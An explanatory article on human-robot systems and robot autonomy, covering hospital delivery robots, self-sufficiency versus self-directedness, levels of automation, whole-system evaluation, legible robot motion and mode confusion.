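# Human-robot systems and robot autonomy: predictability, failure handling and overtrust

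## What are a human-robot system and robot autonomy?

A human-robot system is a robot together with the people, interfaces, procedures and organisation through which it does its work. The idea belongs to human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work together. Even a robot that finds its own way down a corridor depends on people to choose its destination, to help if it gets stuck, and sometimes to move a trolley out of its path.

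### The people around a delivery robot

Moxi, a robot from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, carries medicines, linen, laboratory samples and patients' belongings around about 25 American hospitals. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles has three Moxi robots. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes one errand there, in which a Moxi collected samples at a patient's room, left toiletries, called a lift and rolled to the supply room.

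Moxi's users are the nurses and pharmacy staff who send it, load it and empty its drawers. Diligent Robotics (2026) redesigned the handles of the new Moxi 2.0 after hearing from them. Bystanders are the patients, visitors and porters who share the corridors with the robot but don't use it. They can still block it or be hit by it. The distinction between users and bystanders is not always clear. For example, one Cedars-Sinai patient asked whether Moxi could come back and say hello after her surgery.

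A supervisor monitors the robot's work or answers when it needs help. Diligent Robotics claims that Moxi 2.0 "can resolve more situations independently", which implies that some situations still need a person. That person may be in the building or far away. A distant supervisor can either send advice or answers, such as "use the other lift", while the robot controls its own motion (remote assistance), or steer the robot directly (remote operation).

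Maintainers keep the robot working and its surroundings suitable for it. Sergei Runov, who runs a delivery-robot project in Moscow's hospitals, told the Moskva city news agency that his team had to work out routes, set up loading and unloading points, train staff and organise permanent technical support (*Delivery robots help Moscow doctors devote more time to patients*).

The employer, here the hospital, decides where the robot may go and who looks after it, and pays for its use. According to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, Serve Robotics, which owns Diligent, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs Moxi. Robot makers increasingly rent out capacity this way instead of selling the machine outright, so they too remain part of the system long after delivery.

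One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a nurse who loads the robot may later have to free it from behind a linen cart. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends stating separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, because the label "autonomous" alone does not make these clear.

The same robot can also work better or worse depending on the organisation around it. For *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) did an ethnographic study of a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot, closely observing people at their daily work. According to Boinot's summary in *A robot as a co-worker?*, staff in the post-natal unit got on better with the robot than staff elsewhere. Emergencies were rarer there, people had fewer things to do at once, and someone was always available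 to load the linen. This evidence comes from one hospital and an early machine, but testing the robot alone probably could not have revealed this difference between units.

A *supervised robot* has a person who monitors its work or can be called on to support it, either on site or remotely. A *user-facing robot* interacts directly with people who have no special training in using it. An undersea manipulator with a trained operator is supervised but not user-facing. A robot vacuum cleaner at home is user-facing and usually has no supervisor beyond its owner. A hospital delivery robot can be both, since a technician may monitor it while patients and visitors interact with it in the corridor.

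### Two senses of autonomy

Researchers often use the word "autonomy" without defining it. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading venues in the field. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and 98 defined it explicitly. The definitions, whether stated or implied, usually concerned how little a human operator has to do while the robot runs.

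That common definition combines two things that *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) separates. *Self-sufficiency* is a robot's ability to do a task in given conditions without help. *Self-directedness* is the freedom people give a robot to act without outside control. Ordinary language has both senses. French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*, while an "autonomous region" is one that a central government allows to govern itself.

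A robot may be able to cross a ward but not have permission to, or have permission but not be able to. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates these two senses of autonomy with a Roomba, which can vacuum a room without assistance, and a Mars rover, whose freedom of action NASA's engineers kept tightly limited.

Self-sufficiency is also relative to a task and its conditions. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, an American contest for driverless vehicles. Some of the cars could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, and most people would call them semi-autonomous. If the task were only to follow an empty road, the same cars would be fully autonomous. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A delivery robot might be self-sufficient when taking linen from the lift to the store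 at three in the morning but not on the same trip during visiting hours.

### Burden, under-reliance, over-trust and "not well understood"

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, plot the two senses of autonomy on a chart, with self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical axis. Each corner of the chart has its own characteristic problem.

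| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

Suppose a hospital delivery robot cannot get past half-closed fire doors, so a porter walks with it to send it on from each one. The robot is a *burden*, because the porter could carry the samples instead. It has a very short neglect tolerance, which *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes as how long people can leave a robot unattended. Its fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise without loss of performance, is about one.

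Suppose the robot gets better sensors and now passes the doors dependably, but the porter's orders stay the same. The hospital has moved into *under-reliance*, where rules or habits stop a machine from doing what it does well. Bradshaw and colleagues cite NASA's early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because failure would have cost so much. Under-reliance can be reasonable when, as on Mars, nobody can reach the robot to set it upright. How much capability to leave unused for the sake of safety depends on how serious a failure would be, which the chart doesn't show.

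*Over-trust* is the opposite corner of the chart, where a machine has more freedom than its abilities support. A hospital would be over-trusting its robot if it tested it in quiet corridors at night and then let it move freely around the emergency department on a Saturday evening. Freedom and competence ought to increase together, as they do in Diligent Robotics' account of its own product. Andrea Thomaz, the company's founder, said that the first Moxi often had to move conservatively to stay safe in busy hallways, and that better computing, sensors and models let Moxi 2.0 move "with more confidence without compromising safety". This is the company's own claim, and if the gain in competence proved smaller than it believes, the same extra freedom would put the robot in the over-trust corner.

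Bradshaw and colleagues mark the top right corner as a problem, *not well understood*, even though it looks like the goal. For example, suppose a lift is out of service and the robot turns round to take a longer route. The choice is good, and the robot is allowed to make it. But the nurse waiting for the medicine sees only an empty corridor, cannot tell whether the delivery is late or lost, and walks to the pharmacy herself.

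One experiment gives some support for this last case. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 24 students each work with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from simulated rooms and deliver them in a set order. The agent made no mistakes in its tasks. Its autonomy increased across four conditions, from one in which the student directed every small action to one in which a single command started it on the whole job. As the agent's autonomy increased, students found it less demanding to manage but harder to tell what it was doing or would do next. In the fourth condition, the student and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting a trip.

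It is much less clear whether the loss of understanding made the teams slower. Average completion time was worse in the fourth condition than in the third, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The most autonomous condition was not the fastest for 83 per cent of participants, but with four conditions chance alone would give 75 per cent. The experimenters had also deliberately removed every means of coordination except a report that a task was complete. The study therefore shows that a competent agent can become opaque when its designers provide almost no way to follow it, but not that autonomy must have this effect.

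In the chart, Bradshaw and colleagues use "over-trust" to mean that someone has given a machine more freedom than its competence supports. Most experimenters who write about overtrust use the word for what a person believes about a robot or how he or she behaves towards it. Either can occur without the other. A hospital short of porters might send its robot into a ward that the machine cannot handle, even though every nurse on the ward thinks this a bad idea. A visitor might follow a tightly restricted robot through a door because he or she believes it can find the way out. It is clearer to call the hospital's mistake too much self-directedness and to keep *overtrust* for the visitor's.

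### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They did not think that anyone could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so they proposed *supervisory control*, in which a person allocates tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. They also defined ten *levels of automation*, from manual work to full automation. For example, when a delivery robot needs to take a lift, a person chooses which one unaided at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the lifts, a short list, or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but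 does so only on request at level 8 and only if its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving people at all. Any passing of a task or decision between robot and person is a *transfer of control*, and at level 5 every choice of lift requires one. Sheridan and Verplank designed the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers have disputed its use to grade whole machines. Supervisory control spread quickly, and by 1983 the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* was describing a growing class of jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do.

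### Predictability, robustness and trust

*Predictability* is how well people can anticipate what a robot will do. A porter pushing a bed towards a predictable delivery robot can tell on which side it will pass. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those the designers planned or trained for, as when a robot tested on dry floors meets a wet one. A robot can have either property without the other. One that stops at every puddle is predictable but not robust, while one that always gets through, but by a different manoeuvre each time, is robust but hard to anticipate, which may alarm people in the corridor. *Failure handling* is detecting a failure or limit, communicating it and recovering from it. The robot at the puddle might detect that it has stopped making progress, send a message to the ward, and back away to leave the corridor clear.

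*Trust* is a person's attitude, the expectation that the robot will do what they need when something is at stake. A nurse trusts the robot if she expects it to get a blood sample to the laboratory before the sample spoils. *Reliance* is behavior, such as putting the tube in the robot's drawer and returning to her patient. People rely on machines they do not trust, often because nobody is free to do the job by hand. They also sometimes trust a machine but carry the sample themselves because the laboratory is next door. Experimenters therefore cannot infer trust from behavior alone.

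*Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the robot's reliability and the stakes warrant. If a robot misplaced one delivery in a hundred, a nurse could reasonably send toiletries with it without checking that they arrived. The same confidence would be overtrust if the robot were carrying an irreplaceable tissue sample. *Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the robot's actual reliability in the situation, so a nurse with well-calibrated trust would treat the two deliveries differently.

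*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system despite conflicting information or instead of checking for oneself. For example, the robot's screen shows "delivered", a laboratory technician telephones to say that no tube has arrived, and the nurse concludes that the technician must have overlooked it. A *trust bias* is a broader, systematic tendency to trust robots more, or less, than their reliability warrants. Researchers have to look for it in experiments with many people, because one nurse misjudging one robot does not establish such a tendency.

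## Why judge autonomy in the whole system and not in the robot alone?

A hospital choosing between two delivery robots would probably ask which one completes more trips without help. For more than twenty years, a group of researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) has argued that the answer doesn't settle which robot will serve the hospital better. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument is roughly this:

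1. A robot is competent only relative to a task and a setting.
2. Automating a task changes the work that people do and does not remove it.
3. Situations that the designers did not foresee will occur.
4. People then have to step in.
5. Therefore, a robot's performance in isolation does not determine how well the deployment performs.

The conclusion is fairly modest and survives the main objections, but some of the premises are too strong as they stand.

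### How the argument developed

In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) argued that developers underestimate how much their machines will need to coordinate with people in complex settings. They described robots as brittle and literal-minded. People are much better than robots at adjusting to a partner, so they do most of the adjusting. Woods and colleagues distinguished two human roles, the "problem holder" and the "robotic handler". For example, if a hospital robot delivering medicine gets stuck behind a linen cart, the nurse who needs the medicine is the problem holder and the porter who frees the robot is the robotic handler.

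In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics in response to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods thought this unrealistic, because robots cannot reliably recognise people or their intentions, and because the law treats a robot as a product. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so a hospital robot might take orders from a nurse, make way for a visitor and ignore a hacker. The third is that a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can also pass control smoothly to someone else.

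*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Department of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability that helps "the larger human-machine system" to accomplish a mission. It objects to treating autonomy as a black box inside a vehicle, and tells commanders that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

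Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their paper on the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems in response to the task force's findings. The table lists each myth with their reply.

| Myth | Reply |
|---|---|
| Autonomy has only one dimension. | Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can vary separately. |
| Levels of autonomy are a scientific basis for planning development. | Levels oversimplify how people and machines share work. |
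| Autonomy is a "widget", a part that engineers can add. | It depends on how the machine, the work and the situation interact. |
| Autonomous systems are autonomous. | No machine, and no person, is competent in every situation. |
| Full autonomy makes collaboration with people unnecessary. | Nearly all the most challenging deployments have relied on skilled people. |
| More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human effort. | Automation changes the kind of work that people do. |
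| Full autonomy is possible and always desirable. | It is barely possible, and more automation brings new costs. |

These works come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from four separate groups would be. Woods co-wrote three of the works. Murphy co-wrote the three laws and then co-chaired the task force, whose work she and her fellow chair presented in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012). But the task force included retired senior officers and technologists as well as academics, and according to Bradshaw and colleagues, its members unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the military's real problems.

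### Competence depends on the task and the setting

The cars that could follow a road but not cope with traffic have already illustrated this premise. In 2021 Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, gave it a mathematical form. They start by specifying a task: the possible states of the world, the states in which the robot may start, the goal states, a rule for how the world changes, and a time limit. A robot's *behaviour potential* (BP) is the set of all the sequences of states that its program can produce within the time limit. Its *success potential* (SP) is the part of that set in which the robot reaches a goal. Dividing the size of one set by the size of the other gives what they call *fulfilment*:

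Fulfilment = |SP| ÷ |BP|

A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds at the task, so it never needs help. A thermostat that switches an air conditioner on and off has a fulfilment of 1 for keeping a room cool, provided the air conditioner is powerful enough and there is enough time. The thermostat would fail at warming a cold room with the same air conditioner.

Goodrich and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to cross a grid through narrow passages. When the robot moved in the direction it intended 90 per cent of the time and had 60 steps, it reached the goal in all 50 runs. When it moved as intended only 40 per cent of the time and had 40 steps, it never reached the goal. The researchers also changed how much weight the robot's program gave to distant rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings. However, other runs showed that a longer time limit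 alone improved the results.

This premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself imply that we must include people when judging autonomy. A tyre's grip depends on the road, yet engineers still test tyres without drivers. The premise implies only that a buyer can learn very little from a robot's success rate without knowing the task, the setting and the time allowed.

### The substitution myth: the case of the Predator

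The *substitution myth* is the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. In an example from Bradshaw and colleagues, a household robot may do many things by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor its progress and correct it.

The Predator, an American surveillance aircraft with no crew on board, is a larger case. The Defense Science Board reported that designers of unmanned aircraft had largely moved the crew's functions to the ground, where people performed them over a radio link. The Predator also collected so much data that the military needed 30 per cent more analysts to sort through it, and even then only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. On the substitution view, the machine would have replaced the pilot and the rest of the operation would have continued with fewer people.

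The original plans for unmanned aircraft assumed about 20 "orbits", or standing patrols, but commanders' demand then rose to 85, around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. Bradshaw and colleagues call this pattern the *law of stretched systems*, a term from Woods and Erik Hollnagel: people use any improvement in a system to demand more from it, so their workload doesn't fall as expected.

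The Predator case shows that work moved and new work appeared, but not that automation made surveillance more laborious. Crewed aircraft need support staff too, and without knowing how much the data increased, nobody can tell whether each hour of footage took more or less analysis. Commanders also got far more surveillance in return for the extra staff.

The same task force thought more automation would reduce the work. They estimated that letting the Predator take off and land by itself could save 30 per cent of its operating costs. Soldiers often flew small drones in pairs, with one person steering and the other watching the video. The task force believed existing software could replace each pair with one part-time operator in charge of several drones. They thought the military was underusing proven forms of autonomy. A machine can also be worth having when it saves no labour. In a later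 study, the Defense Science Board listed fewer soldiers in danger and faster decisions among the benefits of autonomy.

Automating a task changes people's work and often creates some, but it can also reduce the total, sometimes by a lot. Most buildings no longer have lift operators, though they still need people to inspect the lifts and free trapped passengers. A hospital has to measure whether a given robot will save work, counting the porters' and technicians' time as well as the nurses'.

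### Surprises and the people who deal with them

Nobody can predict everything that will happen in a hospital corridor. Murphy and Woods argued that although any particular disturbance may be unpredictable, some disturbances are virtually certain. Designers should assume, for example, that a robot will sometimes lose its radio signal. The Defense Science Board added that improving the robot can make the problem worse. A program designed to find the best plan can do so only in situations that its designers have modelled well, and tuning it for those situations can leave it less able to cope with others.

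How often surprises happen depends on the setting. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can be a sensible goal in some factory jobs. But factories are predictable largely because engineers prevent surprises in advance, by fencing off the robot and delivering parts in a fixed position. A hospital can prevent some surprises too, for instance by keeping beds out of one corridor, but it can't keep patients away from the robot.

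Not every surprise requires a person to step in. Some robots can find a way around an obstacle they have never met before. In other cases, nobody could help in time. NASA developed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft because radio signals took too long to travel to Earth and back for controllers to handle urgent problems. A delivery robot that meets a running child must also stop by itself. People usually step in after the robot has stopped, to finish the task, repair the damage or decide to give up. A much more plausible premise is that someone has to deal with the consequences when a surprise exceeds what the robot can handle.

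Suppose robot A gets stuck on 5 trips in 100, and a porter always frees it within 3 minutes. Robot B gets stuck on 2 trips in 100, but its hospital has no porter nearby, and each rescue takes 30 minutes. Over 100 trips, robot A loses at most 15 minutes and robot B loses 60. Robot A's deployment works better, even though robot B gets stuck less often.

More capable robots can close this gap and make the people around them less important, but only if the remaining failures don't cause longer delays. If robot B got stuck only once in 1,000 trips, it would lose an average of 3 minutes per 100 trips even with the slow rescue, and the hospital could stop worrying about porters. But if the hospital then dismissed the technician because the robot so rarely needed her, and a rescue took five hours, the average loss would be 30 minutes per 100 trips, twice that of robot A.

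### Does the conclusion follow?

Goodrich and colleagues show when a robot does best alone and when with a person. In their terms, help can *augment* a robot by giving it more ways to succeed, but it can also *diminish* the helper, who has less attention for other work. They compare several arrangements, including a robot that acts and then reports ("do-then-tell") and one that asks before acting ("ask-then-do").

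If the robot can already succeed from every starting point, help only wastes the person's time, and full autonomy gives the best joint result. If it cannot, the best arrangement depends on whose success one measures. In an example from Goodrich and colleagues, ask-then-do made the robot most successful, but do-then-tell produced the best result for the robot and the person together because it took less of the person's attention. Evaluating only the robot would therefore favor the worse arrangement for the pair. They assumed the values in this example and did not measure them, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

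Even when no people are involved, a robot's performance in isolation can be a poor guide to how the whole system performs. Goodrich and colleagues ran 1,800 simulations in which swarms of 50, 100 or 200 identical robots looked for a goal and told their nearest neighbours when they found it. In open space, a larger share of the robots reached the goal as the swarm grew, because more robots were searching and the news spread further. With many obstacles, about 20 per cent of the robots reached the goal in swarms of 50, but only a small percentage in swarms of 200. The obstacles had split the swarms into groups that could not pass on the news. The researchers set the number of obstacles in proportion to the number of robots, so swarm size alone may not explain the fall.

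Judging autonomy in the whole system is compatible with buying and testing components separately. Engineers have to test components separately because, unlike an evaluation of a whole hospital, a test of one part is cheap and repeatable and shows where a fault lies. The Defense Science Board recommended that the military buy autonomy software separately from vehicles so that it could upgrade one without replacing the other. Component tests can give a hospital sufficient reason to reject a robot, but not to deploy one. No hospital should use a robot whose brakes fail on a test track, however good its porters are. But even if the brakes work, the hospital still doesn't know whether a porter can get a bed past the robot once it has stopped.

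### The dispute over levels of automation

If a deployment's performance depends on more than the robot, it is doubtful that one number can describe the robot's autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels have nevertheless inspired many attempts to grade whole machines. The Defense Science Board found that the American armed services were spending considerable time and money on defining such levels, and told the Department of Defense to abandon the debate.

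The task force thought levels of autonomy were counterproductive because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Levels also wrongly imply that a machine stays at one level for a whole mission, when it can be at several at once. A drone may keep itself steady without help, follow a route that its operator has approved, and leave the operator to decide what to film. The division of work can also change between take-off, flight and landing. The task force did not blame Thomas Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment. Later planners misread them as steps towards ever more advanced machines.

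The task force proposed that, instead of using levels of autonomy, designers examine which people in the chain of command would use each function, how the division of work would change during a mission, and what the system would lose in exchange for each gain. The Pentagon adopted at least the language of this proposal. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) used the task force's definition of autonomy and three-part framework to introduce the department's plans.

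Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels are not consistently ordered. For example, a delivery robot at level 8 of the original scale reports what it has done only when someone asks, while one at level 9 decides for itself whether to report. The scale ranks the second robot as more autonomous, but if that robot chooses to report every delay, its supervisor will know more and have more chance to intervene than the supervisor of the first.

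Goodrich and colleagues make this problem precise. On their definition, one robot has a higher level of autonomy than another only if it can succeed in every way that the other can, and in at least one more:

LOA(R₁) > LOA(R₂) if and only if SP(R₁) ⊃ SP(R₂)

Three programs each ran through the same 50 trials on a grid. The first succeeded in every trial where the second did, and in others too, so it ranked above the second. The third succeeded in only two trials, but one of those was a trial that both others failed. So neither the first nor the third ranks above the other, even though the first succeeded far more often. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, which orders some pairs but not others, a *partial order*. A buyer who needs a single ranking would have to decide which kinds of success matter most, and a hospital and a warehouse might decide differently.

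Other researchers defend the use of autonomy levels. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) argues that a robot's level, from remote operation to full autonomy, influences how people and robots can interact. A longer technical report by the same researchers, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, sets out a ten-point scale. It suggests that developers can use the scale to categorise a robot and to check whether its level suits the task, by considering the level's effects on matters such as trust, workload and people's awareness of the situation.

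This version of levels avoids some of the criticism because Beer and colleagues ask what a robot *should* do as well as what it can do, and they make the level depend on the task and the environment. Researchers also need some vocabulary of this kind to compare results, since people may steer the robot in one experiment and only approve its choices in another. But Beer and colleagues concentrate on one person working with one robot, so their scale is less useful for a hospital ward where a nurse, a porter and a remote technician all deal with the same machine.

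Researchers can also mean different things by a high level of autonomy. Most, but not all, mean that the operator has little to do. Kim and colleagues point out that the choice of definition can change the explanation of a result. For example, people might hesitate to approach a robot. The loss of control may explain their hesitation if autonomy means that the user has less control, but if it means a sophisticated mind, the robot's intelligence may seem threatening.

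The critics are right that levels should not be used to grade whole machines or plan their development. Levels are still useful for describing who does what in one function at one time, which is close to their original purpose. A hospital could usefully record that its robot chooses its own route but asks before entering a lift, whereas it would gain little from knowing that the robot was "level 6".

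### The argument in 2026

IJtsma and Hargis (2026) claim in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* that autonomous systems "routinely fail" to deliver the expected benefits in the field, and that the more advanced a robot is, the better it must be able to cooperate with people. They also treat coordination as work. A supervisor who checks a robot's battery before sending it on a long errand is doing work, even though she isn't moving anything herself.

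IJtsma and Hargis rely on earlier studies and reviews for the claim about failures in the field. Their own contribution is a computer model for comparing ways to share work before anyone builds the robot. They demonstrate it on a case from disaster robotics and do not claim that it predicts real performance. They work in the Ohio State University department that Woods belonged to when he co-wrote the three laws, so their view is not entirely independent.

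A more direct test would be to put the same robots into many organisations and measure how much of the difference in results came from the robots and how much from the organisations. Mutlu and Forlizzi's hospital study did this on a small scale, and found that staff in one unit got on better with the same robot than staff elsewhere. Robotaxi services may allow a larger test because they have large fleets and remote staff.

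### Where does the system end?

A delivery robot depends on porters and nurses, but also on the lift company, the telephone network, the manufacturer and the hospital's budget committee. If all of them counted as part of the system, nobody could finish evaluating it. Defining the system this broadly can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, since a manufacturer can always point to someone else who might have prevented an accident.

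Evaluators can draw the system boundary around whatever could change the decision they have to make. They first state that decision, the task, the setting, the time limit and the harms that concern them. Then they consider each person, device, procedure and organisation connected with the work, and ask what would happen if it were absent, late or mistaken while the robot stayed the same. If this could realistically change the results enough to change the decision, it belongs inside the system and they should test it. If not, they can leave it out, but they should write down what they have assumed about it.

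IJtsma and Hargis propose a model that evaluators could use to identify the people they need to consider. It represents work as a network of functions, each of which uses some resources and produces others, so one person's or robot's action can produce what another needs. Evaluators can follow these links outwards from the robot. IJtsma and Hargis also distinguish between being *able* to perform a function, having the *authority* to perform it, and being *responsible* for the outcome. A ward manager may not know how to free a stuck robot but may have the authority to ban it on busy evenings, so an evaluator who looked only for people who handle the robot would miss her.

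The boundary of the system depends on the decision. A manufacturer choosing between two wheel motors can leave out the porters' rota, but a hospital deciding whether to send urgent blood samples by robot at night has to include it, because there may be only one porter on duty. Both can probably leave out the electricity company, as long as they record the assumption that the supply is reliable. If power cuts are common, they should test what the robot does when the lifts stop.

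This rule works only for changes that someone thinks of. If an incident shows that something outside the boundary mattered, the evaluators should move it inside and test again. Including people in an evaluation does not mean blaming them. The night porter belongs inside the boundary because a slow rescue could spoil a blood sample, but if the robot stopped because of a defective wheel, the manufacturer is still responsible for the wheel.

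## What makes a robot's behaviour predictable to people?

A hospital porter who can predict what a delivery robot will do next can hold a door for it or keep a bed out of its way. Otherwise, he has to stop and watch it. How well he can predict its behaviour depends on both the robot and what he knows about it, so nobody can measure predictability by examining the robot alone.

Three properties are easy to confuse. A robot is *repeatable* if it does the same thing under the same conditions. People can *anticipate* it if they can tell what it will do next. They can *infer its goal* if they can tell from its movements so far where it is heading or what it is reaching for.

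Suppose a hospital robot takes the left-hand lift whenever its battery is below 40 per cent, because that lift is nearer the charger. The robot is perfectly repeatable, but a porter who can't see the battery level will think it chooses lifts at random. Another robot always passes beds on the right but leaves a gap that varies from 50 to 80 centimetres. It is less repeatable, yet the porter can anticipate it well enough to push a bed past. He may also see that a robot is heading for the pharmacy but not know which side of a linen cart it will pass on.

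### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave a mathematical form to the difference between anticipating a movement and inferring a goal. They use "predictable" in a narrow sense, for a movement that an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. A movement is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out by watching. The two inferences run in opposite directions:

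Predictable motion: high P(path | goal)

Legible motion: high P(goal | path)

The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(path)

Here P(goal) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the robot moved, and P(path) is the probability of the path, summed over all possible goals.

Suppose a robot arm faces two cups, and an observer thinks it is equally likely to reach for either. The arm can reach straight for the left cup or swing out to the left first.

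| Reach | Probability if the goal is the left cup | Probability if the goal is the right cup | Observer's probability that the goal is the left cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Exaggerated | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

For the straight reach, the calculation is (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.56. For the exaggerated reach, it is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.91. The exaggerated reach is less predictable, because an observer who knew the arm was going for the left cup would expect it to go straight there. But it is much more legible, because hardly anyone would expect an arm to swing left on its way to the right cup.

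Dragan and colleagues based their probabilities on the idea, taken from psychology, that people expect others to act efficiently. In their model, the more a path costs (for example, because it is longer), the less an observer expects it. The model also has to take account of time, since anyone can tell which cup a robot wants once its hand is touching one. The legibility score of a whole movement is therefore an average of the observer's probability at each moment *t*:

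Legibility = ∫ P(goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start, so a movement scores well if it reveals its goal early.

Dragan and colleagues tested the model by showing people a reaching motion towards one of two objects, made by a point on a screen, a two-armed robot or a person. The results supported the model's prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict, so a designer sometimes has to choose between them.

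Exaggeration helps less when observers already have a good idea of the goal. If someone has just asked for the left cup, an observer might put the probability that the robot will reach for it at 0.9 before the arm moves. The straight reach would then raise this to 0.92 and the exaggerated reach to 0.99. The straight reach is probably better here, since it is quicker and leaves little doubt.

Too much exaggeration also confuses people. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's path could depart from the path an observer would expect. People with no experience of robots found the movements more legible within that limit, but movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the robot's goal. The calculation with two cups cannot show this effect because it assumes that the arm must be reaching for one of them. If the arm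 moves strangely enough, a real observer will start to wonder whether it is reaching for something else or has broken down.

Legible motion also seems to help people who work with a robot, not just those who watch it. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical human-robot collaboration. The results suggested that both kinds of motion improved performance and made the work more fluent.

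A more recent study measured the benefits and costs in *shared autonomy*, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot's software guesses the target and helps. The arm has no goal of its own here, so what its motion needs to reveal is the software's guess about the person's goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, scored each possible action by comparing its probability under the guessed goal with its probability under the likeliest rival:

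Legibility of an action = ln [P(action | guessed goal) ÷ P(action | likeliest rival)]

In the cup example, this gives a score of about 0.2 for the straight reach and 2.3 for the exaggerated one. A score of 0 would mean that the person learned nothing from the action. The software then chose the action with the best combination of legibility and progress towards the target.

In a simulation, 20 people used a game controller to move a dot towards one of two targets very close together, with help from software. The experimenters paused each trial halfway and asked which target the software had identified. When the software helped by the most efficient route, people answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials, hardly better than chance. With moderately legible help they were right in 96 of 100, and with highly legible help in 99. But some participants found the highly legible version too assertive,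 and on average the group rated it no better to collaborate with than the moderate version.

Fifteen people then tried the method on a real arm, reaching for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible help reduced their effort on the controls by 27 per cent, but each reach took 12 per cent longer because the arm no longer took the shortest path. That is probably worthwhile for a user with a motor impairment. Liu and colleagues warn that a user might find the arm harder to overrule when the software is confident but wrong, which they did not test. They also used only two possible targets, and making a movement legible may be much harder on a cluttered table.

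### "Strong, silent" machines and mode confusion

A robot arm's path can reveal where the arm is going, but much of what a robot will do next depends on things that its movements don't show, such as its battery level, its task queue or the settings someone gave it an hour ago. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and other researchers who studied cockpit automation used the term "strong and silent" for machines that could do a great deal without instructions but gave people little feedback about what they were doing. The agent in Johnson and colleagues' block-collecting experiment fit this description in its most autonomous condition.

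The more autonomous a robot is, the more it matters that it communicates with the people around it. If a robot moves only while someone holds down a button, that person always knows why it is moving. But when a robot can start, stop or change its plan by itself, people lose track of it unless it signals what it is doing.

*Mode confusion is a common result.* Many machines have several modes, in which the same command has different effects. Suppose that pressing "go" on a delivery robot normally sends it to its next ward, but when its battery is low, the robot switches to a return mode in which "go" sends it to the charger in the basement. A nurse loads a blood sample, presses "go" as usual and walks away, and the sample goes to the basement. The robot did what its designers intended and would do the same every time, but the nurse was wrong about which mode it was in. Because the robot had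 changed modes by itself, nothing she did would have alerted her.

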